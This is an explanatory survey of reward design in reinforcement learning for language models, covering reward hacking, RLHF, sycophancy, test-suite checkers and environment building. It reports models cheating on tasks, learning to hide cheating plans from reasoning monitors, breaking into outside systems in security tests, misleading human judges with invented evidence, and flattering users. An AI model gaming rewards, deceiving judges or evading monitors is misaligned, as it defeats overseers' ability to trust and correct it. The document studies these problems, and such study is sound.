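The most direct remedy is to repair the environments. Maco-RL's developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files. The developers of *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited the environments before training, but the model kept finding flaws, so they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of the faulty environments were public, and other developers use them too.

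Telling the model not to cheat takes much less effort. The next table gives cheating rates. The Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, and cover tasks that a model cannot complete honestly. The METR figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and cover a task that may have been possible to complete honestly.

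| Model and task | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| METR's 2025 test, asking for intended methods only | 80% | 95% |

In two of the five cases, the instruction made cheating more common. The newer Claude model responded better than the older one, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks.

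Another approach is to detect cheating and penalise it. Models that reason in writing often discuss their plans, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads this reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions. But a penalty can teach the model to hide its cheating. When they also penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, with strong enough training pressure it learned to leave such plans out of its written reasoning but kept cheating, so the penalty would have seemed to work to anyone who read only the reasoning.

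*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reproduced the problem in six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model. The monitor could detect only some forms of cheating, and penalties failed to suppress the others. The paper instead proposes gradient routing, which directs what the model learns from flagged attempts into a separate part of the network that developers can later remove. This is meant to capture undetected cheating too, but it does not always work. In one environment, when the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable forms, the model still cheated about 60% of the time.

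Other methods are meant to limit the effects of cheating that developers fail to prevent. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the model still learned to cheat but no longer developed the wider misbehaviour, presumably because it had not broken any rule. Højmark and colleagues caution that the method is only a partial fix and can still have undesirable effects.

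OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in honesty, fairness and similar traits into its usual reinforcement learning. The resulting model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which included measures of reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*.

### Commercial incentives and untested cases

AI companies have a strong business reason to solve reward hacking. A model that gets its reward by copying leaked answers does not learn to program, and customers do not want code that only appears to work. If reward hacking holds back models' abilities, developers will have to fix it to make progress.

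The newest models offer some support for this view. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. But Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All these companies have the same commercial incentive, so the incentive does not guarantee a fix. Even an agent that cheats at only 0.8% of its opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a day with 100 opportunities.

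A more serious objection is that the incentive applies mainly to cheating that somebody notices. Training against known flaws may remove the cheating that developers test for and leave the rest. A reward-seeking model would be especially hard to assess, since it would behave well whenever it believed the test rewarded good behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned and still found its misalignment very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests.

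In 2026 several AI models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking in training a plausible contributing cause. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe in its own models, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

The commercial argument is therefore convincing for cheating that makes a product visibly worse, but much weaker for cheating that neither the grader nor the customer can detect. A fairer test of a remedy would use flaws that the developers did not know about when they trained the model. Anthropic now includes a security exercise with no permitted solution in its pre-release checks, but it added this only after the incidents had shown that such a test was missing.

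## Human judgement as a reward signal

People can judge work that no program can check, such as a summary, a poem or a piece of advice. They can also recognise good work they could not produce themselves. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and no developer can hire enough people to read them all. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a sample of the attempts, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements and scores the rest.

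### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
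3. The researchers trained the model from step 1 by reinforcement learning to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

Developers ask people for comparisons instead of scores because people give comparisons more consistently, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

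The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. With a gap of 2 points it is 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, and a gap of 1 point here equals about 174 Elo points.

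Training reduces $-\log P$ for the answer the person preferred. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Only the gap between scores affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary.

In step 3, the policy $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

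where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_0$ the model from step 1 and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.46 points. This limits the over-optimisation described in the previous section, because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those that people ranked.

### Early results

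Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair. The program learned from these choices and never saw the game's score. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips without a hand-written formula for a good one, using 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour.

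On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback. In the racing game Enduro, the program trained with human feedback outperformed a standard method trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

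InstructGPT showed that the method also worked for language. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Much of this improvement came from training InstructGPT to imitate the example answers, but contractors still preferred it 73% of the time to a model trained only on those answers.

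The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in their training data, so they predicted one person's preferences nearly as well as another person would. However, a single score per answer cannot represent both sides when people disagree.

### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models learn mathematics and programming mainly from verifiable rewards, but according to Lambert their training still includes a lot of RLHF. A program can check the final number in an answer but not whether the explanation is clear.

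OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually direct account of how a leading company combines these rewards. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model, but OpenAI does not disclose them.

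Developers also pay experts to write problems, reference answers and marking guides, which a model can then apply (a later section covers this).

### Why developers train a judge

Developers can also train the policy directly on the human comparisons, without training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by replacing the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's log-probabilities, measured relative to those of the starting model.

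*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why training a reward model on human comparisons, then training a policy against that model, works better in practice than training the policy on the comparisons directly. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The paper also proves that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same range of judgements.

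In the main experiment, models with 1.4 billion parameters learned to write summaries from human comparisons, and GPT-4o judged how often each model's summary was better than one written by a person. Training the policy directly on the comparisons reached 49.7%. The researchers also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and trained the policy on the best and worst of each 25 with the same loss. This reached 56.1% from the same starting point and with the same number of training steps. Using the reward model in this way after direct training raised the result to 59.3%, while a second round of direct training reached 52.2%.

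The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks learn simpler tasks from fewer examples. A limited set of comparisons would then be enough to train a model to judge summaries well, but not to write them well. Reinforcement learning uses the judging model's scores as a reward to train a model to write summaries that score highly.

One piece of evidence is that a small reward model was nearly as good as a large one at picking the best of several summaries by a larger policy. The researchers also tried two tasks in which judging should not be simpler than writing:

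- The models had to write summaries of only two words. The reward model raised the success rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%.
- The score was the overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge has to know the reference to score this correctly, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The reward model brought no improvement (0.352, against 0.354 for direct training).

The results match the explanation, and the researchers found evidence against five alternatives. But they used small models on one kind of task, with another model as the final judge. They expect a larger advantage on long tasks, such as those agents perform, but did not test any.

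### Cost and speed

In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 5.3 million attempts in 198 hours. Lambert notes that training with verifiable rewards may also go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Each pass produces new answers to score.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and paid them $1.50 to $3 per judgement. At those rates, judging 5.3 million attempts would take 265,000 hours and cost $8 million to $16 million. About 1,300 people would have to work around the clock to keep up with the training run, which cost $202,000 in computing.

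A reward model avoids most of this work. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. Even so, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in wages, against $25 for computing. Expert judgements cost far more. ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing needed to train on them. Even if that data cost were overestimated tenfold, the annotations would still cost 17 times as much as the computing.

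People also have to keep comparing behaviour during training, because the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the beginning, the policy later reached situations that the reward model had not learned to score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

### Faults that judges cannot see

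A reward model trained on human judgements also learns people's mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to exploit them. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run and test.

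For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
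|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the first. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

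The question-answering result is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code showed the policy only the start of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they repeated one of the three experiments, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

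They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model but cut the passage as before, accuracy hardly rose, though it did not fall. They reran only the experiment with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the programming result. It includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that such cuts are common in practice and that real judges often have no time to check a long source.

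The reply has some merit, because a person who approves a report without reading its sources is in the same position as that reward model. But the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing text. The question-answering experiments therefore show that training can teach persuasion when the judge lacks the facts, but not that it usually does so when the judge has them.

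### Judges who like agreement

People can also prefer a worse answer when they have all the facts, for example because it agrees with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

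The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well on the standard tests and users in a small trial liked it. None of those tests measured sycophancy. The trial, much like the new reward, measured whether users were pleased, so it could not reveal the reward's bias.

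Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in the reward grows during training. If training perfectly maximises the objective given earlier, the new policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. A weaker penalty raises this to 65% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 93% at $\beta = 0.25$. If correction scored 1 point higher instead, agreement would fall to 8% at $\beta = 1$.

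To see which case is more common, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, considering more answers made sycophancy more common on that 30–40% of prompts and less common on the rest.

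Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the effect exactly. But the method requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts, whereas hired evaluators usually judge answers to other people's. If the conjecture is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by relying more on independent judges.

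### Helping people to judge

One response to these problems is to give human judges better tools. Wen and colleagues list several, such as splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests for a program, having a model critique an answer, and having two models debate it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues measured the effect of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two language models that had read it argued for opposing answers and quoted passages as evidence. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Some of this gain must have come from seeing parts of the story. But judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite for a single model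 arguing unopposed.

This is encouraging, but each question had a known correct answer, and one of the debaters always argued for it. If both debaters defend wrong answers, the judge cannot choose a correct one. Wen and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. The debate result also does not show what happens when a policy trains for thousands of steps against judges who rely on debates.

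Another option is to detect deception from a model's internal activity, but here too a method that works on one kind of model may not work on another. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of its training.

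## Programs that check answers

A program that checks answers takes very little computing power to run, returns the same result every time and is unaffected by how persuasive an answer sounds. These advantages over human judges are why developers first applied reinforcement learning for reasoning to mathematics and programming. But a program checks only what someone has written it to check, and the three common kinds of checker (answer keys, test suites and proof checkers) check very different things.

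### What a pass certifies

An answer key holds the correct result for each problem, and the checker usually accepts equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. The checker ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right in about 4 of 16 attempts.

An answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved. *Rethinking verifiability*, a blog post, distinguishes these problems from tasks that come with a way to check answers, such as a programming task with tests. A model can run the tests while it works and correct its mistakes. With a competition problem, only the developers have the key, so the model has to learn to work without it.

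Passing a test suite shows that code behaves as expected on the cases tested. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of programming tasks, is built in the usual way. Its developers take two consecutive versions of a real project, where the second fixes a fault or adds a feature. The model's code has to pass the tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. It also has to pass the tests that already passed on the old version, which shows that it has not broken anything they cover.

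A formal proof checker checks the whole argument. In Lean, the best-known system, users write both a theorem and its proof as code, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. The remaining risk is that the theorem is stated incorrectly. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of a formula can produce a theorem that is true but not the one its author meant.

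| Checker | What a pass certifies | How a wrong attempt can pass | How a right attempt can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches | Faulty reasoning or a guess reaches the right answer | The key is wrong, or the program cannot read the answer |
| Test suite | The code works on the tested cases | The fault lies outside those cases | The tests demand details that the task never mentioned |
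| Proof checker | Every step follows | The formal statement differs from the intended one | The proof skips a step that a mathematician would accept |

### Are checkable tasks the trainable ones?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Many tasks, such as a sudoku, are far quicker to check than to do. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years, far longer than proposing one. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance makes every later check quick.

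Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions to the same problem can be ranked by quality, not just marked right or wrong.

His main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few uncheckable tasks for comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is better evidence, because it improved most on the kinds of task its reward could check and did badly on general requests.

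A fast, reliable check is not enough to make a task learnable. A program can test a guess at a random 20-character password instantly, without noise or dispute, but training would be useless because every wrong guess scores the same and finding one password doesn't help with the next. Wei suggests that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems gives a continuous score. That average can rank models, but it doesn't show which of 16 failed attempts at one problem came closest.

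He could reply that guessing such a password is not "possible to solve", but if every checkable task that resists training counts as impossible, nothing could refute the second half of the claim. A checking program is also not strictly necessary, since human feedback improved summaries and conversation without one. The claim holds up better if it says that training is faster, and harder to fool, where a good check exists.

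### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics has Wei's first four properties almost to perfection. What it lacked was data, because people have written very few proofs in formal languages. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, dealt with the shortage by producing its own. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training:

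1. A Gemini model, fine-tuned for the purpose, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
2. A second language model, combined with the AlphaZero algorithm, searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement. Steps in a proof took the place of moves in a game.
3. Lean checked the results, and training on each verified proof made the model better at finding others.
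4. The improved model went on to harder problems.

The system could tolerate bad translations in step 1 because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and proving or disproving it is still valid practice. Searching for disproofs as well as proofs helps because a faulty translation will often be false.

In self-play, the opponent keeps the task at the right difficulty, and AlphaProof had two substitutes for this. Its problem library covered a wide range of difficulty, so there was usually a problem within its reach. During the Olympiad, it also generated variations of each contest problem and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original.

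The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad had six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two in algebra and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

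The systems' score can be compared with the contestants' scores, but they worked under different conditions. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the systems did not have to interpret the questions. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

Google DeepMind had also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language in 2024, and a year later that approach had caught up with formal systems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad with models that wrote ordinary proofs for human graders. Two systems that work in Lean, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, each produced machine-checked proofs of five of the six problems. So strong mathematical ability doesn't require formal checking. But formal checking makes it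 certain which attempt succeeded, so a system can make thousands of attempts at an open problem and return the correct one. Mathematicians then only have to confirm that the statement and its definitions match what was intended, which is much less work than reading a long proof.

### When tests reject correct code

Test suites are much less dependable. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 real software repair problems and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

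OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered problems that models often failed, but those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark.

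In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

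An over-strict test can reward memory instead of programming skill, because a model that has seen the original solution can pass it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its chain of thought from the project's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or problem details from memory.

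In training, a test or answer key that rejects right answers does the most damage on problems the model has nearly mastered. Suppose the key is wrong, and 15 of 16 attempts give the true answer while one matches the key. GRPO gives that one attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each correct attempt −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the error.

A checker can also misread a correct answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, found that a base model reasoned correctly on 1.8% of a set of mathematics problems but was marked wrong because of how it wrote the answer. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project in which a model learned to paint by writing code. When the scoring program timed out, it returned zero, the same score as a bad painting, so the developer, Sergio Paniego, left those attempts out of the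 group.

### When tests accept bad code

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Besides over-strict tests, the engineers found tests that an incomplete fix could pass. They picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

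Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often code that passes its tests is good enough to use. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier.

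The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their judgement was noisy. METR measured the models against that rate and still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that did not fix the fault or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had one try with no feedback, so METR does not read the result as a limit on what they could do.

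METR also found that the tests rejected a valid change on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are more common.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

One response is to build the maintainers' judgement into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own code and spent over 40 hours on each. Each task has blocking criteria, which a solution must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A solution that fails any of them scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for quality.

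The grading combines several checks. One program runs the model's own tests against the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has missed the fault. Another limits which files the model may change. A language model adapts the reference tests to the solution's function names, so that a valid solution does not fail because it uses different names. Language models also grade readability, which introduces the errors of model judges. The task writers then test their own graders by submitting a wrong solution designed to pass and a valid but unusual one that should pass.

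In one task, the model had to route every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so no test of the output would have caught the mistake. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to the new place and the rest to the old one.

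Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria per task than the previous version and gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a fault in one place and the same fault exists in a related place, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because the review found subtle flaws in the accepted code.

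This standard is closer to what users want, but it is hard to apply to large-scale training. At 40 hours each, 10,000 tasks would take about 200 working years. The standard also loses some of the agreement that Wei puts first on his list, since METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

### The business of building environments

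Developers need many of these tasks, and an industry has grown to supply them. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at companies that build environments and at AI developers. Environment builders sell working copies of websites and office programs, and software projects with bugs to fix. A copy of a spreadsheet program might come with hundreds of tasks, such as summarising revenue by region, and a program compares each result with a reference. Mathematics and programming came first, and office work is now one of the main areas of growth.

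Buyers want tasks that the current model can sometimes do. Several interviewees gave a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 28% in 16. A task with no successes may be impossible, so builders have another person solve it without seeing the answer. Developers may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

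The wording of a task can greatly affect the pass rate. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in a calendar environment built by the data company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named the exact calendar and about 40% when they described it in ordinary language.

The interviewees' most consistent demand was that models should not be able to cheat. For example, a coding agent might find the fix in a later version of the project that the builder forgot to remove. Graders need many rounds of correction. The founder of a company that builds environments said finding experts was easier than managing them. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers worried that contractors might secretly use a language model to do the work. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

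A task for a reinforcement learning environment usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a complex programming task occasionally reaches $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of the messaging program Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Most of these prices come from people who sell or buy environments. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

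Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for tasks. They assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. With 64 attempts per task in each of five training runs, computing costs $2,400 per task, so a poor $100 task would waste far more than it saves. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, and their assumptions favour that conclusion. The $15 is a retail price for xAI's Grok 4, and the 500,000 tokens are a forecast. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt they saw at the time, the total would be $480. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much shorter attempts cost about 4 cents each.

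Demand has shifted toward reinforcement learning. Scale AI, another supplier, told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026).

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes part of the mix of tasks used to train its open Nemotron models. It reports that Nemotron 3 Super trained with 21 checkers and 37 datasets on about 1.2 million attempts, roughly a quarter as many as R1-Zero made on a few kinds of problem. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists training areas that include command-line work, office tasks, software engineering, web search, mathematics, science, safety and chat. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that one stage of a smaller project consisted of about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tasks that use office tools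 and 15% exercises in producing output in a fixed format. The developers grouped these partly because they take similar amounts of time to answer and check, so fast tasks do not have to wait for slow ones.

### Whether the gains carry over

Wei expects AI to be much stronger at checkable tasks than at others. The gap will be less serious if training on checkable tasks also improves performance on the rest. In earlier experiments, training on mathematics did not consistently improve performance in other subjects. But comparisons between a model trained on mathematics with checked answers and one trained on human preferences change both the problems and the reward, so they can't show which one caused a difference in performance.

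Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on sets of 5,000 prompts, using the same algorithm throughout. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without a reference. The last column gives the share of general requests on which a judging model preferred the trained model's answer to another model's, adjusted for length.

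| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
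| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers raised programming scores by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved responses to general requests, but far less than chat training did. More checkable data did not close the gap with chat training, since another model trained on 46 times as many web questions reached only 30.3%.

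More surprisingly, chat training with a reward model improved mathematics as much as training on checked mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model encodes something about correctness. Alternatively, almost any reinforcement learning may bring out skills that a base model already has, as random rewards did for an earlier Qwen model. But they report the same pattern for a Llama model, and random rewards did little for Llama models. On the hardest competition problems, training with the checker scored slightly higher than training with the reward model, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

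The conversation scores also call for some caution, because a model trained to score well with one automatic judge may score well with another for that reason alone. When Yin and colleagues switched the judge to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's score dropped from 61.2% to 21.9%, but it still beat the models trained with a checker, which scored 8.9% and 11.4%.

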